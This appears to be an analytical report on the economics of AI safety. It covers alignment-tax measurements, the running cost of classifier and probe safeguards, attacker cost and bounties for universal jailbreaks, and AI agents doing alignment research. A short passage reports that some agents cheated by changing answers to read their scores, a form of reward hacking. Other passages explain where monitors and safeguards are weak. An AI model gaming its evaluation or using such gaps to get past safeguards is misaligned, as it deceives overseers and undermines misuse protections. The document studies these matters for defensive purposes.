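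Whether developers will pay depends most on the height of the peak. A sudden peak is also harder to handle than a gradual one, because nearly all new spending might have to go to safety for a while. There could be several peaks, or none if researchers finish the safety work early.

The two theories are compatible. Young's theory concerns the price of a given amount of safety, which may fall as models grow. A safety tax function also reflects how much safety the models need, which may rise.

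### Why the measurements don't form a series

Much of the apparently rapid progress in the published numbers comes from the choice of model, examples and tests. In March 2025, safety training lowered the reasoning score of Huang's model by 31 points. In 2026, Sun and colleagues reported a loss of less than one point, or a small gain. But they also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward, without their new method, and the loss on their largest comparison was only 0.9 points.

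The STAR-1 examples allow a more direct check, because two teams used them in 2026 on reasoning models with 7 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues measured a loss of 17 points, and Sun and colleagues a loss of 4. The models came from different makers, and the studies shared only one test. If the same safety examples can cause a loss four times as large in one study as in another, comparing studies from different years can't show a trend unless the change is very large.

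The studies also calculate the tax differently. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score before safety training minus the score after, so the tax is negative when the model improves. Sun and colleagues count any improvement as zero. An average of taxes calculated their way would be too high, because it would include the losses but not the gains.

A data series on the alignment tax would require the same safety target, tests and method for each new model generation. Canale found no study that directly measured how much effort or lost capability a fixed safety target requires as models grow. The closest studies mostly compared two to five model sizes or mixed models from different families, and many stopped at 70 billion parameters. The method would also need updating as attacks change, so linking results from old and new versions would be a problem, as it is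 with the attack sets for classifiers.

Outside researchers also have trouble measuring the tax because they need the unaligned model as a baseline. Companies that keep their weights private rarely share the pretrained version, so most public results come from openly available models, which are usually smaller. If a developer added safety data during pretraining, it would have no baseline either. To find out what the data cost, it would have to train a second model without them, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full size. Small pairs of models would be much cheaper, but Canale's results suggest that small models can understate the effort that large ones need.

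Developers that still do their safety training at the end can measure the tax more easily because they have versions of each released model from before and after that training. They could run one fixed set of tests on each pair and publish the points lost, the false refusals, and the extra computation needed to make up the loss.

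## The running cost of safeguards against misuse

The best public record of the cost of running safeguards alongside a model comes from two Anthropic papers, published a year apart, on the classifiers that guard the company's Claude models.

### How a classifier guards a model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One checks the user's request and can block it before the model answers. The other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues trained both classifiers on examples that a model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as buying restricted chemicals.

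The classifiers cost money to run because they are language models too, and they process the same text as the model they guard. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, the average request was 19,323 tokens long, including the earlier conversation, and the average answer was 607. Sharma and colleagues valued these tokens at Anthropic's list prices. The guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model behind both classifiers, cost $0.80 per million tokens read. At those prices, an average exchange costs about 6.7 cents for Sonnet and about 1.6 cents for the classifiers, an inference overhead that Sharma and colleagues put at 23.7%.

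The overhead is therefore mostly a ratio of two list prices, which include profit margins as well as computation. It also depends on which model the classifiers protect. The same classifiers would add only about 5% to the cost of a model five times as expensive as Sonnet.

False refusals arise because some harmless requests look much like harmful ones. A developer that lowers the threshold for blocking requests catches more harmful ones but also blocks more harmless ones. Harmful requests are also rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. Out of 100 million requests, it would block 950 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

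Sharma and colleagues tuned an early prototype for security above all, and it refused about 44% of the chat service's traffic. They then lengthened the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. The improved version covered only chemical weapons and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This figure is approximate because it represents only about 19 conversations. With the prototype's wider list of dangerous topics, the improved method refused about 1.74%.

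### The figures for 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems, all covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets the computing cost of the previous generation at 100 and gives the others relative to that.

| System | Model it guarded | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
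| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, which closes gaps that remain when each classifier sees only one of the two. It was more secure than the previous generation but cost 50% more, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers as well as the requests, replacing the smaller model that had read the answers before.

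The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in cost relative to the exchange classifier, but the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the previous generation. Paid testers found serious jailbreaks in the production system at about a quarter of the earlier rate, so the reduction did not come from weaker protection.

Refusals fell much less than cost did. The production system refused about a third less traffic than the previous generation, but slightly more than either the exchange classifier or the cascade.

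### Where the savings came from

In a cascade, a cheap model screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better and more expensive classifier. An exchange that looks suspicious to the cheap model gets a closer look instead of a refusal, so the developer can let that model raise many false alarms. If c₁ is the cost of screening an exchange, c₂ the cost of the full classifier and f the share of exchanges passed on, the average cost is

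c₁ + f · c₂

In Anthropic's cascade, the screening model cost about a third as much to run as the full classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average cost was therefore about 43% (33% + 10%) of the cost of running the full classifier on everything. Screening made up about 77% of the cascade's cost.

Anthropic also rebuilt the full classifier on a newer small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the software around it more efficient. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues credit this change alone with a threefold saving. They report a 5.4-fold saving from this change and the cascade together, but multiplying the separate savings gives about sevenfold, so the separate figures must be approximate. Any company that used Anthropic's small models for sorting email or summarising documents would also have gained from the newer model, which was not a safety invention.

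The largest saving came from replacing the screening model with a probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. The model uses them to choose its next token and then normally discards them. A linear probe takes the list x, multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

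p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probe needs little extra computation because the guarded model has already processed the meaning of the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

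The researchers had to train the probe carefully to make it useful. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, so they gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not block an answer. On a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The two made different mistakes, so a weighted average of their scores did better than either. The production system uses such an average for every exchange that the probe passes on for further checking.

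With a probe, c₁ is close to zero. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average cost is about 0.055c₂. That is about an eighth of the cascade's 0.43c₂, which matches the fall from 27.8 to 3.5.

Nearly all of the remaining cost is now f · c₂. To reduce it further, Anthropic can make the full classifier cheaper or have the probe send it fewer exchanges. Sending fewer is risky because the full classifier, which is stronger, never checks an attacker's request that the probe misses.

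### Comparing the two papers

The previous generation in the 2026 paper is a later version of the 2025 system and guards a different model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give only its relative cost, so drawing one cost curve through both papers, from 23.7% to about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%), assumes that the previous generation's overhead was also 23.7%.

Anthropic has given one absolute figure, in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which puts the overhead at roughly 1% if the company applied the system to Claude Opus 4's traffic. But the system ran on Sonnet 4.5, which had a fifth of Opus 4's list price. If the 1% is a share of what Opus 4 costs to run, the same classifiers could add closer to 5% to the cost of running Sonnet 4.5. The levelized-cost example used 1% for the newer classifiers, which is reasonable for an expensive model but may be too low for a cheaper one.

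Anthropic has a commercial reason to publish ratios instead of costs. In 2025, before the production system existed, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes for the company. Their paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives an overhead of 25% for a large separate classifier, 4.25% for retraining only the last layer of the guarded model, and 0.1% for a simple probe. The last two figures are illustrative because the true values would reveal confidential details of the model's design.

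The refusal rates are even harder to compare, and the size of the improvement depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Refusals before | Refusals in the production system | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 0.05% | 87% |
| 2025 paper, wider list of topics | 1.74% | 0.05% | 97% |
| 2026 paper, previous generation | 0.073% | 0.05% | 32% |

Anthropic advertises the 87% figure, which compares extra refusals in a sample of conversations with the share of queries that the 2026 system flagged during a month-long trial on real traffic, when it blocked nothing. The 2026 system also covers more kinds of weapon. The 32% figure has the most consistent basis, although the traffic and the guarded models still differ.

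An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues found a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology, and every false refusal fell on those, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% for the scientists making them.

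### No learning rate

Anthropic doesn't publish how many tokens its classifiers have screened, so nobody outside the company can calculate a learning rate for them. We can assume a number, but the result depends almost entirely on it. The table shows the learning rate for several possible increases in cumulative use, given a fall in relative cost from 100 to 3.5.

| Increase in cumulative tokens screened | Doublings | Learning rate |
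|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 97% |
| 8-fold | 3 | 67% |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 40% |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 29% |

If the number of tokens screened grew eightfold between the two generations, the learning rate for classifiers would be 1 − 0.035^(1/3) = 67%, far above the rates for solar modules and wind turbines. The number would have to grow about 7,000-fold for the rate to be as low as solar's 23%.

Even with the true number, there would be only two generations to compare, and a curve with a constant learning rate fits any two points exactly. The exchange classifier and the cascade add little, since they were steps in one research project rather than products that each spent years in use. Replacing a screening model with a probe is also a one-time saving. Another 29-fold reduction would need a different idea or a much cheaper full classifier.

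### Google's probes and the cyber domain

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design at Google, with probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every exchange with a model as capable as the guarded one could double the cost of the service. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a classifier made from a large language model, and Google now uses probes in its public Gemini products.

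A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlapped. If using Flash to guard a model of its own size would double the cost of running that model, the cascade would add about 2%, which is close to Anthropic's figure. But Kramár and colleagues did not publish an overhead for the service as a whole.

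Cybersecurity is a hard domain for a classifier because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The table gives some of the error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured.

| Detector | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Legitimate security requests flagged | Attack requests missed | Attack requests missed in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
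| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the score when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, which solves most of the problem. Training an existing type of probe on very long prompts gave Kramár and colleagues a similar error rate but made training 22 times as expensive. In the levelized-cost formula for a safeguard, the chosen probe therefore saves on development rather than on computation.

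All four detectors flagged legitimate security requests far more often than ordinary ones. This was partly a choice: when Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as 25 times as bad as one on a harmless security question. That is sensible for a product with hundreds of millions of users, few of whom work in security, but it puts most of the burden of false alarms on those few.

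OpenAI also uses a cascade for biology, in which a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. For cyber misuse it has automated monitors, and it acknowledges in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that they may affect legitimate security work while it adjusts them. Security professionals can apply for access with fewer restrictions. This lowers false refusals without a better classifier, but OpenAI then has to decide whom to trust. OpenAI has not published an inference overhead for any of these systems.

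### Fallback instead of refusal

During 2026 developers began to answer many flagged requests with a less capable model instead of refusing them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company may reroute requests that look like cyber misuse to an older model, GPT-5.2, and expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says the company released Claude Fable 5 in June with "deliberately conservative" safeguards and with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology and cybersecurity.

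Fallback lowers the cost of each false alarm, since the user still gets an answer, but it can also make developers more willing to accept false alarms. Suppose a classifier refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and each refusal costs the user 10 cents. The average cost is 0.005 cents per harmless request. If the developer switches to fallback, each false alarm might cost only 1 cent in lost quality. But if the developer also widens the classifier to flag 2% of harmless requests, the average cost quadruples to 0.02 cents.

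Anthropic widened its classifier for Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which the company published in August, explains that Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one, instead of delaying the release. The company accepted more false alarms to avoid what Leike calls the time-to-deployment tax, so a record of classifier costs alone would not show why false alarms increased.

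The figures from before and after this change aren't comparable either, because a refusal rate of 0.05% counts answers that users never received, whereas a fallback rate counts answers from a somewhat weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, the company also bills customers for certain requests that its classifiers stop before the model has written anything. A measure of the developer's computing bill would leave this charge out.

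### Lower unit cost, wider coverage

The cost of checking a token has fallen, but developers now check for more kinds of misuse. The classifiers behind the 23.7% figure covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, run classifiers on every user request. At launch, Fable 5's checks covered cyberattacks, biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning. The categories checked on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 include distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and the development of advanced AI models. Some of these checks protect the company's business as well as the public, so not all spending on classifiers is spending on safety.

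Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year running its model and adds one safeguard that increases this cost by 23.7%, or $23.7 million. Later, it spends $1 billion a year running models and has five safeguards that each add 1%, or $50 million in total. Each safeguard is now about 24 times cheaper relative to the model, and together they add 5% to the running cost instead of 23.7%, but the developer spends about twice as much on safeguards.

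Safeguards against different dangers may share some of that cost. Any number of probes can use the same activations, so adding a probe for a new danger costs almost nothing. But each probe can flag additional exchanges for the full classifiers to process. If five probes each flagged a different 5.5% of traffic, the full classifiers would have to process more than a quarter of all exchanges.

A chart of cost per token would not show this growth, because it comes from increases in the number of dangers and the amount of use.

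Some of the checking has also moved to customers, especially those who build agents. OpenAI's developer documentation advises companies whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed action against an approved scope before the agent carries it out, pause ambiguous ones for human approval, and keep logs. Each check uses the customer's computation or staff time, which no developer's figure for inference overhead includes.

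## What it costs an attacker to defeat safeguards

A safeguard that costs less to run is an improvement only if it is still hard to defeat. Security researchers measure that difficulty by attacker cost, which is the time, money or number of attempts an attacker needs. The idea was first used in cryptography. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker who can do no better than try them one by one will need about half that many tries on average, a number called the work factor. At a trillion tries a second, this would take about ten hours for a 56-bit key and about 5 billion billion years for a 128-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the defender's.

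Ordinary software has no key length, and nobody can calculate how many steps it takes to find a programming mistake. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed estimating the cost by offering money. He defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. If a firm can buy a working attack on a rival's product for $10,000, the rival's cost to break is at most $10,000, because a criminal could have bought the same attack. To put a lower bound on its own product's cost to break, the firm can offer $10,000 for every flaw reported and repair each one. Once the reports stop, it can claim a cost to break of at least $10,000. The security company RSA published rewards of up to $200,000 for breaking the keys in its encryption system, and Schechter thought this might have helped persuade the industry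 to adopt the system.

The method assumes that people who can break a system will sell what they know to whoever pays most. HackerOne, a company that manages reward programmes, worked with researchers from MIT and Harvard to model the trade in undiscovered software flaws. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes the model, concludes that price alone does not control this market.

Schechter's reasoning also applies best to attackers who want money. He suggests that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, provided the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A terrorist doesn't weigh the cost of an attack against the money it would bring in. *Economics of Software Security* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) separates the strength of software, measured by the expected cost of finding a vulnerability, from the risk of using it,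 which also depends on the number of potential adversaries.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

In *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, Lie and Satyanarayanan proposed using public challenges to produce numbers for comparing security systems. AI testers now do something similar. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past a model's safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

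AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and over seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. But the attack used on the earlier model was already public, so the 10 minutes covered only finding and applying it, not the time someone else spent devising it. The later model required a new attack. It was still harder to break, but the 40-fold difference overstates how much harder.

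AISI doesn't name the models or say whether one company made both, which matters because safeguards also vary widely between models of the same age. The table gives AISI's other comparisons. One of the times comes from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's team.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
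| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open and closed weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

A developer could show a rise from 10 minutes to 5 hours, or no rise at all, depending on which requests it tested. AISI found that progress had been much more limited outside biology.

It also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI took attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, measured how often they succeeded against models from six companies, and compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. If robustness came with capability, building better models would also raise attacker cost. Davies instead attributes the gains to targeted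 investment by companies. A rise in attacker cost may then reflect a larger safety budget rather than better technique, and it's impossible to tell which from the hours alone.

Davies describes time to attack as a "pretty rough metric". His team has become better at attacking as defenders have improved, so a defence that took it seven hours to break in 2025 may be stronger than one that took seven hours a year earlier. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate real risk, because the test doesn't establish whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

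### Prices in 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports attacker cost in dollars. The researchers, who work with the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, ran the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models in July 2026. A program drew 1,000 of the attacks at random from a very large pool, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one or more of five domains, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon.

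| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the $14,000 as an estimate of what an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks doesn't rule one out, because that result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

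The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and exclude the cost of building them. Timm and colleagues regard the figures as a way to compare models, not as what an attack would cost someone without the tools. They also left out whole classes of more powerful attacks, which may include a cheaper way to break the two strongest models. Schechter defines the cost to break as the lowest cost by any method, so $14,000 is not a lower bound on it.

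The same attacks on earlier models give a short, mixed record of change between generations. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, so the test can't show whether their successors are stronger. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-chosen attacks that worked in biology fell from 10 to none. In the other four domains it stayed about the same or rose, and the random attacks found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3. The cost of attacking Grok therefore rose in biology but probably fell overall.

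Attackers can switch models, so if both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 can do a task, an attacker pays the $58 it takes to break Grok 4.5, however hard Fable 5 is to break. A chart of the cost of breaking the best-defended model could therefore rise for years while the price attackers actually pay stayed the same.

### Counting discoveries

In 2025 AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 in its work on AI agents with Gray Swan. These counts mean little without the number of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report both vulnerabilities and attempts for the four Anthropic classifier systems whose running costs fell steeply. Paid testers tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than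 five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Hours to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 27 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 33 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 |

The production system's low rate rests on a single discovery, which is very little evidence. If the production system were exactly as weak as the previous generation, testers would have expected

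λ = 13 × 198,000 / 695,000 ≈ 3.7

discoveries. If discoveries occur at random and independently, the chance of seeing one or none is

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) ≈ 0.12

So a system that was no better would have produced a result this good about 12% of the time. That figure treats the old rate as exact, but the rate is based on only 13 discoveries, and allowing for this uncertainty raises the chance to about 15%. For the 12% to fall to 5%, testers would have had to make roughly 254,000 attempts and still find only one serious vulnerability.

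The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems taken together. They had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and if all four systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur less than 5% of the time. These results aren't enough to rank the newer systems against each other. For example, if the production system had the same vulnerability rate as the cascade, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in it about 48% of the time.

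The attempts are also not independent, so all these figures are less certain than they look. Testers made about 114 attempts an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, so each attempt was a small step in a longer effort. Several discoveries could have come from one talented tester, and thousands of failures from one who gave up early.

The production system ranks best by rate but third by hours to discovery, behind the exchange classifier and the cascade. Testers reported the hours themselves, and the figures are not all comparable. They cover every serious vulnerability for the production system and the cascade, but only attacks that answered all eight questions for the previous generation (four attacks) and the exchange classifier (one). Cunningham and colleagues also compare the quickest discovery for each system. The production system is best by that measure too,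 because testers found a serious vulnerability in each of the others in under 30 hours.

Someone who hired the whole group of testers would have paid for all 1,736 hours, not just the successful tester's 30. At $100 an hour, the discovery cost $3,000 if we count only that tester's time and $173,600 if we count everyone's. An attacker who doesn't know in advance who will succeed faces a cost closer to the larger figure.

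Anthropic also changed the test between systems. For the cascade and the production system, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme, and stopped deducting attempts from a limited credit. The extra information should have made these newer systems easier to break, so they may be stronger than the counts suggest. Free attempts could have made them look stronger than they are, because testers may make more careless attempts when attempts are free, which lowers the rate per attempt without any change in the safeguard.

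### What a bounty shows

Anthropic paid for these discoveries through bounties, which were capped at $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. No bounty tester found an attack on the cascade that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Under Schechter's method, this could be a sign that such an attack cost more than the reward. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort, so the programme had not reached everyone who could break the system, or had not offered them enough.

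The pay may explain some of this. A tester who earned $35,000 for 30 hours of work would make more than $1,100 an hour. But if that were the only reward, it would average about $20 an hour across the 1,736 hours that all the testers spent on the production system. Someone with rare skills might reasonably prefer a salary. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence of a high attacker cost, especially when few people know of the offer or qualify to take part.

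Bounty testers also differ from the attackers whom safeguards are meant to stop. Testers can work openly, while criminals risk bans or arrest and may need new accounts, which raises their costs. A state intelligence service may have better staff than any bounty programme and care little about the price.

Skill makes a large difference even with the same tools. In FAR.AI's test, 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. None of the estimates include the years it took to acquire that skill. Part of it may become cheaper, since AISI reported in February 2026 that an automated method could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

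### One discovery, many uses

Because jailbreaks are so easy to copy, the cost per use depends on how many people use one before the developer blocks it:

c = D/n + a

The average cost of using a jailbreak is the cost of discovering it divided by the number of uses, plus the cost of applying it once. Suppose discovery costs $14,000 and applying the jailbreak costs almost nothing. If the developer blocks it after 10 uses, each use costs about $1,400. If 1,000 people each use it once before the developer blocks it, each use costs about $14. Attackers can't spread the cost of factoring one RSA key across other keys in this way, because factoring one leaves the others as hard to break as before.

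A developer can thus raise the cost per use by making jailbreaks harder to find or by noticing them sooner. AISI lists faster repair among the reasons some models have become harder to jailbreak. Developers can't repair a model whose weights anyone can download, because they no longer control the copies.

Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks from their red-teaming on Claude Opus 4, which normally answered 74% of GPQA questions correctly. It scored 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. An attacker who needs expert help with a weapon may find such answers useless. However, Timm and colleagues cite newer research indicating that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. If so, attacker cost could fall even if the safeguards and the time it takes to beat them stay the same.

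Waiting limits how much effort an attacker needs. In 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who can wait that long can use an unprotected model instead of breaking a protected one. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models are still worthwhile because delaying misuse gives governments and defenders time to prepare. A safeguard that takes 100 hours to defeat might protect a given capability for half a year, and one that takes 10,000 hours would protect it for little longer.

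### The defender's cost and the attacker's

We can divide what a defender spends by what an attacker spends. In the levelized-cost example, an invented chat service paid $32.5 million a year for the first version of its safeguard and $6.5 million a year for the second. Suppose attackers' time is worth $100 an hour, and they need 27 hours to defeat the first version and 30 hours to defeat the second, as successful testers did with Anthropic's previous-generation and production systems.

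| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's yearly cost | $32.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Attacker's cost per discovery | $2,700 | $3,000 |
| Ratio | About 12,000 to 1 | About 2,200 to 1 |

The ratio falls 5.6-fold, almost entirely because the safeguard is cheaper. The attacker's cost rises by only 11%. If we instead measure the attacker's effort in attempts per serious vulnerability, it rises from about 53,000 to 198,000, and the ratio falls almost 19-fold. That larger improvement depends on the single discovery in the production system.

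The ratio of 2,200 to 1 compares the cost of a year of protection against everyone with the cost of one person's success, so it can overstate the defender's disadvantage. If 5,000 people each had to find their own jailbreak, they would spend $15 million in total, more than twice what the defender spends. If one of them found a jailbreak and shared it, the group would spend about $3,000.

The ratio also leaves out the harm an attack would do. Spending $6.5 million to prevent $1 billion of damage makes sense even if the attacker spends almost nothing. Developers also cannot make the ratio irrelevant by raising the attacker's cost beyond anyone's means, as cryptographers can. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

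Attacker cost per use is more useful than hours to first discovery for deciding what to buy next. Suppose a jailbreak costs $3,000 to find and 1,000 people use it before the developer blocks it, so each use costs $3. For $1 million a year, the developer could buy a filter that doubles the cost of discovery, raising the cost per use to $6. For the same money, it could hire a team that notices jailbreaks sooner and blocks them after 100 uses, raising the cost per use to $30. The team is the better purchase, but measuring only the hours to first discovery would show no benefit from it.

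## What research, testing and human review cost

Besides the computation behind their safeguards, developers pay researchers to invent protections, evaluators to test models, and people to review what the filters flag. Most of this spending doesn't rise with each use of a model. Safety work seems to include some costs that fall and others that don't, as in wind power, where turbines got cheaper but installation did not.

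### Research by AI agents

In 2022, Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, but that ratio may not hold for larger models. If alignment work costs a fixed $1 million, it takes up 20% of a $5 million budget but only 1% of a $100 million one. Leike expected developers to spend more on aligning expensive models, though, because a larger budget justifies a larger team. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he also separated the one-time cost of finding a method that would work on all later models from the cost of work that developers must repeat for each generation.

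In 2026 researchers began to publish prices for alignment research done by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000 for tokens and model training, or $22 for each of the 800 agent-hours.

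Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate in a later Anthropic study, their time would cost $16,800, or about $730 for each hundredth of a point. The agents cost $18,000 and added 74 hundredths to the human result, at about $240 each. That $18,000 doesn't include the human work of setting the problem, building the scoring system and catching cheating. If that work took two researchers a month, at 160 hours each, it would add $48,000 at the same hourly rate.

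Some agents cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time and using the change in their score to work out the correct label. The researchers had not predicted any of the tricks they found. The best honest method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47). When the team tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents had made research on a small test problem cheap, but they had not yet produced an improvement Anthropic could use.

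In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one with about half an hour of training on a single chip. The experiment also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

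Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' winning method, the best of about 150 attempts, probably owed something to luck. The size of the gap also depends on whether the agents are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

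Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. This figure and April's $22 don't show that automated research became 80% cheaper in four months, because the $4 covers only the fees for running Claude, while the $22 also includes the cost of training the test models. The two experiments also used different problems.

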